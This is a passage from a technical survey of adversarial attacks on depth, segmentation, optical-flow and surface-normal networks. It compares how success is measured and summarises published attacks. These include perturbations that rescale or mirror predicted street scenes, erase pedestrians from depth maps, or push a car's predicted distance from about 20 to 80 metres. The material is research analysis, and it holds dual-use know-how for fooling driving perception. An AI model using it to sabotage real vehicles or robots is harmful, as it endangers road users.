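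A minimum deviation sets a condition for each input instead. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, trained a network to add fog to road photographs so that a steering network would turn the wheel the wrong way. If N is the steering network and φ(x) the foggy version of image x, the attack succeeds when

‖N(φ(x)) − N(x)‖ ≥ θ.

Machiraju and Balasubramanian set θ to 0.5 radians, about 30 degrees, and trained the fog generator to reduce θ − ‖N(φ(x)) − N(x)‖, along with other losses that kept the fog realistic. Because θ is a constant, it has no effect on the gradient. Unless the software stops the loss at zero, training keeps increasing the deviation whatever the value of θ. The formula therefore doesn't explain why they saw worse image quality with θ at 0 and longer training with θ at 1 radian.

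They also reported average deviations, not the share of images that met the condition. For one steering network, AutoPilot, the average on foggy images was 1.81 radians. Retraining the network on foggy images reduced the average to 0.17 ± 0.4 radians, well below θ. But if 0.4 is the standard deviation, the attack must still have succeeded on some images, because values between 0 and 0.5 with a mean of 0.17 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.24.

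Unlike a steering angle, a depth map consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, so a minimum deviation for depth also requires a way to combine the errors at individual pixels. Under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, an error of 1 millimetre at each of the 307,200 pixels of a 640 by 480 map comes to 0.55 metres, the same as an error of 55 centimetres at a single pixel. With θ at 0.5 metres, both would count as successes, though neither would matter much to a robot.

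Evaluators can also fix the error and search for the smallest perturbation that causes it. For classifiers, Balda and colleagues describe a robustness measure of this kind: the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation, divided by the size of the image and averaged over the test set. For depth, the evaluator first has to choose an error τ. If L₀ is the error on the clean image and gⱼ the gradient for colour value j, the first-order approximation behind FGSM gives

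ε ≈ (τ − L₀) / Σ|gⱼ|.

For example, suppose the clean error is 0.3 metres, τ is 1 metre, and the gradients add up to 35 metres on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The required budget is then about 0.02, or 5/255. The true minimum may be smaller because the approximation ignores the curvature that an iterative attack can exploit.

The smallest budget that produces a given error doesn't show how large the error becomes at higher budgets. Two networks might both reach an error of 1 metre at 5/255, but at 8/255 one could be off by 1.5 metres and the other by 20.

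### Ground truth, the clean prediction and the target

Each of these criteria also needs a reference, which can be ground truth, to measure the output's error under attack, or the clean prediction, to measure how far the attack moved the output. Let e be the mean absolute error of the clean prediction and c the mean absolute change that the attack causes. The mean absolute error under attack then lies between |c − e| and c + e.

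For an accurate network, measuring against either reference gives almost the same result. If e is 0.1 metres and c is 2 metres, the error under attack is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres. If e is also 2 metres, the error under attack can be anything from 0 to 4 metres, so the attack may even correct the prediction.

An inaccurate network can therefore look robust when the evaluator compares its predictions only with ground truth. In the example below, a pixel is correct if it passes δ1, and an attack moves a pixel if it changes the predicted depth there by a factor of 1.25 or more.

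| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 90% | 40% |
| Moved from correct to wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Moved from one wrong depth to another | 5% | 50% |
| Correct under attack | 50% | 30% |
| Fall in δ1 | 40 points | 10 points |
| Moved in total | 45% | 60% |

The attack changed the predicted depth at more pixels in network B than in network A, but most of those pixels in B were already wrong. δ1 therefore fell only a quarter as much for B, which makes B look four times as robust. Because δ1 is the share of pixels predicted correctly, it can't fall for a network that has no correct pixels.

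Measuring the change from the clean prediction avoids this problem and requires no ground truth. Balda and colleagues use this method for tasks such as adding colour to a grey photograph, where the correct answer is generally unknown. However, it counts every change as damage, even one towards the true depth. It also favours a network that gives the same output for every image, which Nguyen and Raff note is immune to attack but useless. Evaluators who use this method should therefore also report the network's accuracy without an attack.

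In a targeted attack, the gap between the prediction and the attacker's target shows whether the attacker got the intended result, but not how much harm the attack did. Suppose an attacker wants a car at 20 metres to appear at 100 metres, and the prediction moves only to 60. The attack has missed its target by 40 metres, but the predicted distance to the car is now three times the true one.

### GD-UAP and the generalised fooling rate

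Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, needed a success measure that worked for several tasks. Their attack, GD-UAP, computes a universal perturbation without the network's training images and without a task-specific loss. It feeds the perturbation δ into the network on its own and makes the internal layers respond as strongly as possible:

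maximise Σ log ‖lᵢ(δ)‖, subject to |δⱼ| ≤ 10 on the 0–255 colour scale,

where lᵢ(δ) is the output of layer i. The logarithm means that doubling the response of any layer adds the same amount to the total. When someone later adds δ to a photograph, these extra responses interfere with the features that the network extracts from the scene.

The attack starts from random noise and updates it repeatedly by gradient steps. Values soon reach the limit of 10, after which further steps in the same direction have no effect. When the share of values at the limit stops growing, the algorithm halves the whole pattern, which keeps its shape but leaves room for more changes. The algorithm also tests the pattern, δ, on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset and stops once the fooling rate no longer improves.

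Mopuri and colleagues also tried two variants that use more information. One adds δ to random noise with the mean and value range of real images, so that the network's inputs during optimisation are closer to those it will receive later. The other adds δ to real training images.

To compare the damage across tasks, they proposed the generalised fooling rate (GFR). Let M be an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to R, F(x) the clean prediction, and F(x + δ) the prediction under attack. Then

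GFR(M) = (R − M(F(x + δ), F(x))) / R.

The clean prediction replaces the ground truth in M. If M is classification accuracy, GFR is the ordinary fooling rate. If M is δ1, GFR is the share of pixels whose depth changes by a factor of 1.25 or more. The formula needs a measure with an upper limit, so it doesn't work directly for AbsRel or RMSE. GFR also depends on the choice of M, which Mopuri and colleagues consider an advantage because a perturbation may harm one aspect of the output and leave another intact.

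The variant with the value range had an average fooling rate of 69% across six image classifiers when the attacker computed the perturbation on the target network itself, and 45% when the attacker computed it on one of the other five. Random noise within the same budget changed only about 8% to 13% of the labels.

Their results on semantic segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel, show how the choice of reference affects the comparison between networks. The accuracy measure is mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and reference regions, averaged over categories. Under the same variant of the attack, FCN-Alex's mIoU against ground truth fell 35.8 points, from 46.2% to 10.4%, and its GFR was 86.6%. FCN-Alex could not have lost more than 46.2 points, so the drop understates how much the attack changed its output. A more accurate network, DL-RN101, fell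 from 74.9% to 58.7% and had a GFR of 35.6%. FCN-Alex lost about 2.2 times as many points as DL-RN101, but its GFR was 2.4 times as high.

For depth, Mopuri and colleagues attacked two versions of MonoDepth, one with a ResNet50 encoder and one with a VGG encoder, on 697 KITTI test images. Van Dijk and de Croon tested the same network with pasted cars. In the table, AbsRel and δ1 compare the output with ground truth, and GFR compares it with the clean prediction.

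| Perturbation | ResNet50: AbsRel | δ1 | GFR | VGG: AbsRel | δ1 | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 82.9% | – | 0.148 | 80.3% | – |
| Random noise | 0.134 | 82.7% | 2.0% | 0.149 | 80.0% | 0.4% |
| GD-UAP, no data | 0.201 | 68.8% | 21.3% | 0.192 | 70.4% | 15.3% |
| GD-UAP, value range | 0.319 | 46.0% | 47.6% | 0.212 | 65.8% | 22.7% |
| GD-UAP, 10,000 KITTI images | 0.380 | 70.8% | 24.3% | 0.355 | 71.4% | 21.3% |

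The noise row gives a baseline for changes that require no attacker. Random noise with the same limit of 10 moved 2% of the ResNet50 version's pixels beyond the threshold, while GD-UAP with the value range moved 47.6%. A threshold that random noise often exceeds is too low to identify an attack, so evaluators can use such a row to check their threshold.

GFR is larger than the fall in δ1 in every row, by varying amounts. With the value range, δ1 on ResNet50 fell by 36.9 points and GFR was 47.6%. With KITTI images, δ1 fell by 12.1 points and GFR was twice that, at 24.3%. Some of the pixels that moved must have been wrong already, and others may have moved closer to the true depth. A pixel can also move and remain correct. For example, a prediction that goes from 0.85 to 1.15 times the true depth has changed by a factor of 1.35 but passes δ1 both times.

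The choice of reference also affects how two attacks compare. On the VGG version, the attack that used the value range lowered δ1 by 14.5 points and the one that used KITTI images lowered it by 8.9, so the first looks over 60% more damaging. By GFR, the two are nearly equal, at 22.7% and 21.3%. By AbsRel, the attack that used KITTI images did more damage to both networks.

Mopuri and colleagues also list the accuracy of a predictor that ignores the image and always returns the mean depth of the training set. Its AbsRel is 0.361 and its δ1 is 63.8%. A single depth for the whole image would score much worse, so the predictor presumably uses a separate mean for each position in the image, which works because most street scenes have a similar layout. No perturbation can change this prediction, so its GFR is always zero. The ResNet50 version's δ1 under attack is 46.0%, so the attacked network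 estimated fewer depths correctly than the mean predictor did.

### CosPGD: shifting the attack to pixels that are still correct

An attack on a pixelwise output also needs an internal success criterion to determine where to use its budget. Ordinary PGD sums the loss over all pixels. In segmentation, a pixel's loss can keep growing long after its label has changed, so PGD may keep increasing that loss while other pixels remain correct.

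SegPGD, an earlier attack, addresses this by weighting correct and incorrect pixels differently. It starts with most of the weight on the correct pixels and gradually evens out the weights. It requires every pixel to be either right or wrong, so it can't be used for regression. A pixel's weight also jumps whenever its label changes, which can make the direction of the attack unstable.

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaced the two fixed weights with a continuous one. If Fᵢ is the network's output at pixel i, yᵢ the reference and Lᵢ the loss, the untargeted attack solves

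maximise Σ wᵢ·Lᵢ, with wᵢ = cos(ψ(Fᵢ), ψ(yᵢ)).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and ψ is the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. For segmentation, the reference is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the rest. With two categories, if the network gives a pixel's correct category a probability of 90%, that pixel has a weight of 0.99. If the attack reduces the probability to 10%, the weight drops to 0.11, and the attack concentrates on other pixels. The targeted version minimises Σ (1 − wᵢ)·Lᵢ instead, so pixels far from the target have the most weight.

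With a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and 40 steps, PGD reduced the mIoU of the segmentation network DeepLabV3 to 6.79%, SegPGD reduced it to 2.69% and CosPGD to 0.08%. These attacks are easy to compare because segmentation assigns each pixel a label, so an attack has fully succeeded once every label is wrong.

For regression, Agnihotri and colleagues tested CosPGD on optical flow, image deblurring and image denoising. Optical flow is the movement of each pixel between two video frames, given as a horizontal and a vertical distance. They attacked RAFT, a flow network, on KITTI, trying to make it predict zero movement everywhere. They measured the mean distance of the attacked output from this target and from RAFT's prediction on the unaltered images.

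| Attack | Steps | Distance to target | Distance from clean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3 | 20.7 pixels | 11.4 pixels |
| CosPGD | 3 | 20.6 pixels | 11.2 pixels |
| PGD | 40 | 7.3 pixels | 25.0 pixels |
| CosPGD | 40 | 4.8 pixels | 27.4 pixels |

The weights made a clear difference after 40 steps but almost none after three. The two distances add up to about 32 pixels in every row, as they would if the attack moved most predictions fairly directly from the clean output to the target. After three steps, both attacks were still far from the target but had already changed the flow by more than 11 pixels on average.

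In untargeted attacks on the same network, CosPGD and PGD caused very similar mean errors, but CosPGD left fewer pixels beyond an error threshold of 3 pixels or 5% of the true movement. Agnihotri and colleagues interpret this as evidence that CosPGD causes moderate changes over a larger area. However, an attack that concentrates the damage in a smaller area can also produce fewer large errors with the same mean.

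The deblurring results show how a weak attack can mislead an evaluator. They were measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the restored image is closer to the sharp original. After five steps of PGD, the PSNR was 10.27 for the network NAFNet and 10.15 for a simpler baseline, so NAFNet looked marginally more robust. Five steps of CosPGD reduced NAFNet's PSNR to 8.67 and left the baseline's at 10.15. PGD needed 20 steps to produce the same ranking, with 5.95 for NAFNet and 7.85 for the baseline. For denoising, the two attacks were about equally strong.

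*CosPGD* also names disparity estimation in its abstract but reports no experiment on it or on monocular depth. The softmax would cause a problem in both tasks, because a depth or disparity map has one number per pixel, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. All weights wᵢ are then 1, so the untargeted attack is identical to PGD. In the targeted version, every factor 1 − wᵢ is 0, so the attack has no gradient. Even for optical flow, which has two numbers per pixel, the softmax depends only on their difference. A movement of 20 pixels to the right and 20 down therefore has the same softmax as no movement, and an attack with no movement as its target would ignore that pixel although it is 28 pixels from the target. An attack on depth would need a different weight, such as one based on the ratio between the predicted and reference depths.

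Surface normals are already unit vectors, so one could use their cosine directly. With the loss 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angular error, the weighted loss at a pixel is

cos θ·(1 − cos θ).

The derivative of the weighted loss, sin θ·(2 cos θ − 1), is largest at about 32°, whereas the unweighted loss has its strongest gradient at 90°. The weight would therefore shift the attack towards pixels that are still fairly accurate, as intended. But the derivative is negative above 60°, so the attack would increase errors below 60° and reduce larger ones. If the weight were treated as a constant when computing each gradient, the attack would increase errors up to 90°.

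## Targeted perturbations that rescale a scene or remove a car

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a depth map in advance, so success can be measured by how close the prediction comes to that map. Two papers from 2020 brought such attacks to monocular depth estimation. In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020) made networks predict depth maps in which a street scene was nearer, farther, mirrored or missing a pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues pushed the predicted depth of single cars and people towards 100 metres.

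### The objective and the search

Wong and colleagues mainly attacked Monodepth2, the successor to MonoDepth and a leading network for street scenes at the time. They chose the version that learns from stereo pairs because the known distance between the two cameras gives its predictions a metric scale. They tested the attacks on 200 KITTI street scenes, reduced to 640 by 192 pixels, with labelled outlines of every object.

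Let Dᵢ(p) be the predicted depth at pixel i after the attacker adds the perturbation p, and Tᵢ the target depth there. The attack solves

minimise (1/N)·Σ |Dᵢ(p) − Tᵢ| / Tᵢ, subject to |pⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j.

This is AbsRel with the target in place of the true depth. The attacker builds the target from the clean prediction, so the attack needs no ground truth. The search runs as follows:

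1. Start with p = 0.
2. Clip p, which means resetting any value outside the budget to its limit, as in PGD.
3. Run the network on the altered image and compute the error against the target.
4. Subtract from p the gradient of that error, multiplied by a step size.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 500 steps in all.

The search needs no random start because the clean prediction differs from the target, so the gradient is not zero. PGD moves every colour value by the same amount per step, but this search barely moves values with small gradients. One image took about 12 seconds on a single graphics card, and running 800 or 1,000 steps made little difference.

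The four budgets were 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.5, 1.3, 2.6 and 5.1 steps on the 0–255 scale. At the smallest budget, saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase or distort much of the perturbation. Even the largest is below the common budget of 8/255. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images, 20 of which paired an original with a version altered at the largest budget. On average, people spotted the alteration in one of those 20 pairs.

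### Why an attack from segmentation overshoots

An obvious starting point was Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) for networks that label pixels or objects. DAG picks a random wrong category for each pixel, then lowers the score of the correct category and raises the score of the wrong one. It drops a pixel from the calculation once the network mislabels it, and stops when no pixels are labeled correctly or after 200 rounds. It cut the mIoU of the segmentation network FCN-VGG from 65.5% to 4.1%. The same perturbation with its values randomly shuffled had almost no effect.

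One part of DAG moves the output away from the original prediction, and the other moves it towards the target. In segmentation the two parts work together, because the probabilities of all categories add up to 1, so lowering one raises the others. Depth estimates have no such constraint, so moving one away from 20 metres can take it to 22 metres or to 60.

Suppose the clean prediction is 20 metres and the target is 22. With absolute differences, a depth version of DAG would minimise

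|D − 22| − |D − 20|.

Between 20 and 22 metres, both terms move D towards the target. Beyond 22, the first term grows as fast as the second shrinks, so the total stays at −2 and doesn't push the prediction back towards the target. With squared differences, the total simplifies to 84 − 4D, which keeps falling as D grows, so the attack keeps increasing the prediction past the target. DAG's stopping rule doesn't help either, because it relies on a label changing and a depth value has no label.

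Wong and colleagues used an objective that only pulls the predicted depth toward the target. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) had already used this kind of objective in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* to hide pedestrians from a segmentation network. They switched off the loss at pixels that already had the desired label with more than 75% confidence, because otherwise the attack would keep raising the network's confidence there instead of changing other pixels' labels. A depth attack doesn't need this cutoff, because its loss is zero once the prediction matches the target.

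Wong and colleagues adapted DAG to depth and compared it with their own method under the same budgets. DAG consistently ended farther from the target, and its results generally varied more between images.

### Moving the whole scene nearer or farther

Wong and colleagues set the target for rescaling a scene by multiplying the clean prediction by 1 + α, with α at −10%, −5%, +5% or +10%. They measured error against this target, so a lower error means a stronger attack. An attack that leaves the prediction unchanged has an error of |α|/(1 + α), which is the baseline for judging the results.

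| Target | Error with no attack | Error at budget 0.002 | Error at budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% nearer | 11.1% | about 3% | under about 0.5% |
| 5% nearer | 5.3% | about 1% | under about 0.5% |
| 5% farther | 4.8% | about 1% | under about 0.5% |
| 10% farther | 9.1% | about 3% | under about 0.5% |

At the largest budget, the network predicted almost exactly the rescaled scene. Even half a colour step produced most of the intended shift.

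A budget of 0.02 also allowed larger shifts, moving scenes by 30% in either direction with an error of about 1%, and by 45% with an error below 2%, though the results varied more from image to image at these larger shifts. The two smallest budgets reached their limits at shifts of about 15% and 20%. The prediction barely moved beyond those limits, as each further 5 points in the target added about 4 points of error.

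For these larger shifts, Wong and colleagues found that moving a scene farther away generally left less error than bringing it closer. The error measure alone could produce that difference, because it divides by the target depth and so gives the same shortfall more weight when the target is near. If the prediction didn't move, a target 45% farther away would give an error of 0.45/1.45, or 31%, and a target 45% closer would give 0.45/0.55, or 82%.

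A single image doesn't determine the scale of a scene, so the network has to infer it from learned cues. Rescaling may be easy because the attack only has to change the scale and can leave the layout alone. The noise was concentrated along object outlines and on the road. This fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that MonoDepth estimated a car's distance from its vertical position in the image, although the location of the noise alone doesn't prove that Monodepth2 used the same cue.

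The network also responded smoothly to the perturbations. When Wong and colleagues applied the noise for "10% nearer" and the noise for "10% farther" together, the prediction returned almost to normal. When they applied the noise that mirrors a scene at a quarter, half or three quarters of its strength, the predicted scene was partly mirrored. An attacker could therefore adjust the strength of the effect by scaling an existing perturbation instead of searching for a new one.

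They tried two defences. When the altered image was blurred, the prediction at the largest budget was about 3% from the 10% targets, the same error as at the smallest budget without blur. The attacker could thus offset the blur with a tenfold larger budget. Adversarial training, which retrained Monodepth2 to give the same output on altered and clean images, worked better, leaving an error of about 5% at the largest budget. Without an attack the error is 9% to 11%, so the attack still achieved roughly half of the intended shift.

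### Evaluations that would miss the rescaling

Scale alignment almost completely hides an attack that rescales the scene. If the attack multiplies every predicted depth by 1 + α, the fitted scale is divided by 1 + α, so the aligned prediction and every score computed from it stay the same. This holds whether the evaluator fits the scale by least squares or by matching medians. In practice, the attack misses its target by up to half a per cent, so the aligned scores would change by about that much.

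δ1 can miss the attack even without alignment. An accurate prediction still passes the threshold after a shift of up to 25% farther or 20% nearer. An evaluator would need the absolute error or AbsRel, computed on unaligned metric depth, to notice that a car 20 metres away now appears at 22. A 45% shift would place it at 29 metres, which δ1 would register but an aligned score would not.

Liu and colleagues report that foundation models have kept the scale-invariant losses of earlier relative-depth networks. A model that predicts only relative depth has no metric scale to attack. If a model predicts relative shape and metric scale separately, as MoGe-2 does, an attacker would need to change only one number, the metric scale, to rescale the scene.

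### Mirrored scenes and the road at the bottom

Alignment cannot undo a mirrored scene, because mirroring moves near and far surfaces to different pixels. Wong and colleagues made Monodepth2 predict a street with left and right swapped, but this took about twice as much noise as moving the scene 10% farther away. The attack had to create surfaces on one side and remove them on the other. Removing a white wall took surprisingly little noise, and Wong and colleagues suspect this is because white is at one end of the colour range. However, black is at the other end, and attacking black vehicles took a lot of noise.

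Turning a street upside down was the hardest target. At the largest budget, the error was still about 15%, and in some images parts of the cars and the road stayed at the bottom. To find out why, Wong and colleagues gave Monodepth2 upside-down street photographs with no perturbation. It still predicted near depths at the bottom, where the sky now was, and far depths at the top, where the road was. It had evidently learned that the bottom of a street image is near, whatever appears there.

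An error of 15% should also be compared with the error before the attack. Suppose a patch of road at 8 metres and a building at 60 metres exchange places in the target. The original prediction then has an error of 87% at the road and 650% at the building. Against errors of that size, 15% means that the attack flipped most of the predicted scene. Road that stayed at 8 metres where the target was 60 would account for the entire 15% if it covered about a sixth of the image.

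Another experiment gives better evidence that the network has learned a scene layout. Wong and colleagues used the predicted depth of a different street scene as the target. In the predicted depth, the attack could replace a road sign with trees, put walls and vegetation along an open street, or empty a street full of vehicles. The errors for the four chosen target scenes were only 2.4% to 3.4%, and the attack needed only slightly more noise than flipping a scene left to right. The network could produce structures with no basis in the photograph, as long as the road stayed at the bottom.

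Indoors, the order reversed, and it was easier to make the network predict an upside-down room than a mirrored one. Wong and colleagues ran these tests on VNL, then a leading network for NYUv2, which was trained on measured depth. They attribute the reversal to the training images, because rooms have more varied layouts than streets and so teach the network less about what belongs at the top and bottom. Streets are also roughly symmetric from left to right, while most rooms are not, so mirroring changes a room more than a street. Both explanations are plausible, but the test used only 20 images, and the network and its training method changed along with the type of scene.

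### Removing a pedestrian by changing the surroundings

Wong and colleagues also tried to change the predicted distance of one part of a scene and keep the rest. When they tried to shift all objects of one category by 5%, the error was about 0.5% for vehicles and vegetation, but about 3% for people and traffic signs. For a 10% shift, the errors were about 1% and 6%. If these errors cover only the category's pixels, doing nothing would give errors of about 5% and 10%, so the attack moved people and traffic signs less than halfway to the target. They suggest that local changes are hard because the network uses the whole scene to judge each part, but that doesn't explain why people were harder to move than vehicles.

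The target depth map for removing an object was the clean prediction with the object's depths deleted and the gap filled by interpolating between the depths along its outline. The attack made pedestrians and cyclists vanish from the predicted depth map, leaving an apparently clear road. Most of the noise was on the person, but some was elsewhere in the image. Metzen and colleagues had built their targets in a similar way, giving each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest background pixel.

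Two further tests limited the noise to pixels either inside or outside the person's outline. With noise only inside, some people disappeared completely, while others lost only their outer parts. Noise only outside left the person's own pixels unchanged but still made parts of the person disappear, though never the whole person. This shows that a network's prediction for an object depends on pixels elsewhere in the image, so an altered billboard could in principle affect the predicted depth of a car beside it.

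This agrees with van Dijk and de Croon's experiment, in which a fridge pasted into an image appeared in the depth map only after they painted a shadow under it. Their experiment is better evidence of how a network handles ordinary photographs, because a shadow is a natural cue, while adversarial noise may act through connections that matter little for such photographs.

The attack could also move objects. It shifted a cyclist sideways by about 8% of the image, into the path of the car carrying the camera, and raised a vehicle by about 42%, so that it appeared to float. Like the removals, these are selected examples without error figures, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they succeed.

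### One car pushed from 20 metres to 80

Zhang and colleagues measured how far an attack could move single objects across a large test set. They used the 6,852 validation images of the KITTI depth benchmark and selected cars, pedestrians and riders less than 50 metres away. An object-detection network supplied the outlines. If M is 1 on the chosen object and 0 elsewhere, R the true depth and C a fixed distance, the target was

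T = C·M + R·(1 − M), with C = 100 metres.

The attack minimized the squared distance between prediction and target. Its perturbation budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale, about three times the largest Wong and colleagues used, but it ran for only 20 steps.

Zhang and colleagues scored the attack by averaging the predicted depth over the object's pixels, a measure they call masked mean depth. A higher value means a stronger attack, because the target is farther away than any of the objects. They attacked four networks with the same decoder but different encoders.

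| Encoder | No attack | One step | 20 steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20.8 m | 23.5 m | 72.4 m |
| VGG-16 | 20.6 m | 24.6 m | 76.5 m |
| ResNet-50 | 20.8 m | 25.3 m | 79.8 m |
| ResNet-101 | 21.3 m | 31.1 m | 56.7 m |

A single gradient step moved the objects by only 3 to 10 metres, but twenty steps took them to about 80 metres on the weakest network. In one example, Zhang and colleagues varied the target to move a car with a mean depth of 11.4 metres to distances between 4.4 and 80.8 metres, while a nearby pole kept its shape in the depth map.

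They also note that ResNet-50 was both the most accurate of the four networks and the easiest to attack, which fits an earlier claim that accuracy and robustness conflict. Four networks are too few to settle whether that claim holds, and one comparison counts against it, since VGG-16 was less accurate than ResNet-18 but easier to attack.

The two papers' scores can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. For example, one attack might move a car at 20 metres by 10% as intended, while another is meant to move it to 100 metres but reaches only 80.

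| Target | Predicted depth | Error against target | Masked mean depth | Share of the intended shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 22 m | 0% | 22 m | 100% |
| 100 m | 80 m | 20% | 80 m | 75% |

The first attack is perfect and the second is poor when measured by Wong and colleagues' target error. However, the second is far stronger when measured by masked mean depth, and it is also more dangerous for a car that has to brake.

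Masked mean depth covers only the object's pixels, so an attack that pushed the whole scene to 80 metres would score as well as one that moved only a car to that distance. A target error averaged over the whole image can hide a failure to move a small object. If an attack is meant to make a pedestrian covering 1% of the image disappear into a background three times as far away, leaving the pedestrian's depth unchanged adds only 0.7 percentage points to the average error. An evaluation of object removal therefore needs one figure for the object and another for the rest of the scene.

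Later attacks with physical objects have used both approaches. *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) reports the mean depth within the outline of the attacked vehicle. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) reports both the squared error against the target depth, where lower is better for the attacker, and the change from the scene without a patch.

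### Transfer and newer networks

Targeted perturbations worked poorly on networks other than the one they were computed for. Wong and colleagues exchanged rescaling perturbations between Monodepth2, its predecessor MonoDepth, and PackNet, which has a different architecture and loss. The perturbations did not transfer between PackNet and the other two. Even between MonoDepth and Monodepth2, the effect weakened as the allowed perturbation size grew, possibly because a higher limit let the search exploit more details specific to one network.

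In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attack transferred best from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, where the masked mean depth reached 35.5 metres. The other eleven pairings gave 22.8 to 27.4 metres, compared with about 21 without an attack.

Untargeted noise also lost most of its effect when applied to a different network. Mathew, Patra and Mathew (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimators*, computed one fixed perturbation for each of six networks. The perturbation for Monodepth2 raised that network's own RMSE by 101% but MonoDepth's by only 5%. The perturbation for MonoDepth raised its own RMSE by 31% and Monodepth2's by 7%.

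A perturbation computed for one network doesn't transfer to unknown networks, but an attacker can optimise one perturbation for several known networks at once. Wong and colleagues did this for MonoDepth and Monodepth2, and the shared perturbation worked on each as well as one computed for that network alone. Adding the two separate perturbations together also affected both networks, most reliably at the smallest perturbation budget. An attacker who knows the target is one of a few networks therefore doesn't need to know which one is in use. Wong and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their attack posed no practical danger, because it took 12 seconds per image and didn't transfer to unknown networks.

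One reviewer on the NeurIPS review page for *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) questioned whether the findings would hold for most networks other than Monodepth2. That question is still open for the rescaling and mirroring attacks, which nobody appears to have repeated on a current foundation model. Tests of newer networks have often used untargeted attacks. For example, *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) applied ten steps of PGD to a depth network built on DINOv2, using 648 NYUv2 images. Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) wrote that most existing attacks could not shift depth by a controlled amount.

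The bias toward predicting near depths at the bottom of the image may have weakened since 2020, because foundation models train on far more varied photographs. Testing them on upside-down street photographs, as Wong and colleagues did with Monodepth2, would show whether it has.

Object removal has had more follow-up. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2021) removed a shelf and a door from indoor depth maps without access to the network's gradients, but was less successful with a sofa. Its results suggest that tall, rectangular objects are the easiest to attack. Later papers hid objects by physical means. *SSAP* (2024) used a printed patch, which also worked on a transformer-based network. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) removed parts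 of objects in experiments with projected light.

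## One attack generator against segmentation, depth and normals on NYUv2

Wong and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per image because their search started afresh each time. An attacker can avoid repeating the search by training a second network, called a generator, to output a perturbation in a single pass. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues built such a generator, GAP, to attack image classification and semantic segmentation in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). Guo, Xu and colleagues extended the idea to depth and surface normals in *Multi-Task Adversarial Attack* (2020) with MTA, a generator that learns to attack several tasks together. They compared MTA with GAP on category labels, depths and normals, so their results also show how often different measures agree on which attack is stronger.

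### How the generator learns

MTA has one encoder for all tasks and a separate decoder for each. For a universal perturbation, the input is a fixed pattern of random numbers. For a per-image perturbation, it is the photograph itself. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pass the input through the encoder and each task's decoder to get a raw perturbation for each task.
2. If the largest value in a perturbation exceeds the budget ε, multiply the whole perturbation by ε divided by that value.
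3. Add each perturbation to the image and run the attacked network on the result.
4. Compute each task's error against ground truth, and use minus its logarithm as the loss.
5. Average the losses over the tasks and adjust the generator's weights to reduce the average.

PGD resets only the values that exceed the budget, whereas step 2 shrinks every value by the same factor. If ε is 5, a single raw value of 50 shrinks all the others to a tenth of their size. The generator therefore does better if it spreads the noise evenly, and Poursaeed and colleagues observed that GAP learned to do this.

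Each decoder produces its own noise, so MTA makes three altered versions of a photograph, one to attack each task. The depth and normal errors below therefore come from different altered images.

### Why the loss uses a logarithm

If Lᵢ is a task's error on altered image i, and n is the number of images, the loss for that task is

−(1/n)·Σ log Lᵢ.

The error is cross-entropy for segmentation, mean absolute difference for depth, and a dot-product loss for normals. Guo and colleagues gave the three tasks equal weight.

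Without the logarithm, the task with the largest gradients would control the shared encoder. If the depths were in millimetres instead of metres, their error and its gradient would be 1,000 times as large, and the encoder would learn almost nothing except how to attack depth. The logarithm prevents this because, by the chain rule,

∇ log L = ∇L / L.

The factor of 1,000 appears in both ∇L and L, so it cancels. Only the proportional change matters, so doubling an error always adds log 2, or about 0.69, whatever its unit. The decoders don't need this correction, because each one receives gradients only from its own task.

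Dividing by L also shifts the attack away from tasks it has already damaged heavily. As the depth error grows from 0.63 to 1.65 metres, the factor 1/L falls from 1.6 to 0.6. The same happens between images, because the formula takes the logarithm before averaging over them. Raising the error on two images from 1 to 2 metres each counts as much as raising it on only one of them from 1 to 4 metres, even though the second gives a higher mean error.

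The logarithm cancels the unit, but the choice of error function still matters. Squaring an error doubles its logarithm, and therefore its weight. The normal loss 1 − cos θ behaves much like a squared angle. At 33°, a 1% larger angle raises the loss by about 1.9%, so normals have almost twice the weight of depth. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem when training multi-task networks by scaling every task's gradient to the same length. Squaring a loss changes the length of its gradient but not its direction, so after scaling it doesn't affect the balance between tasks.

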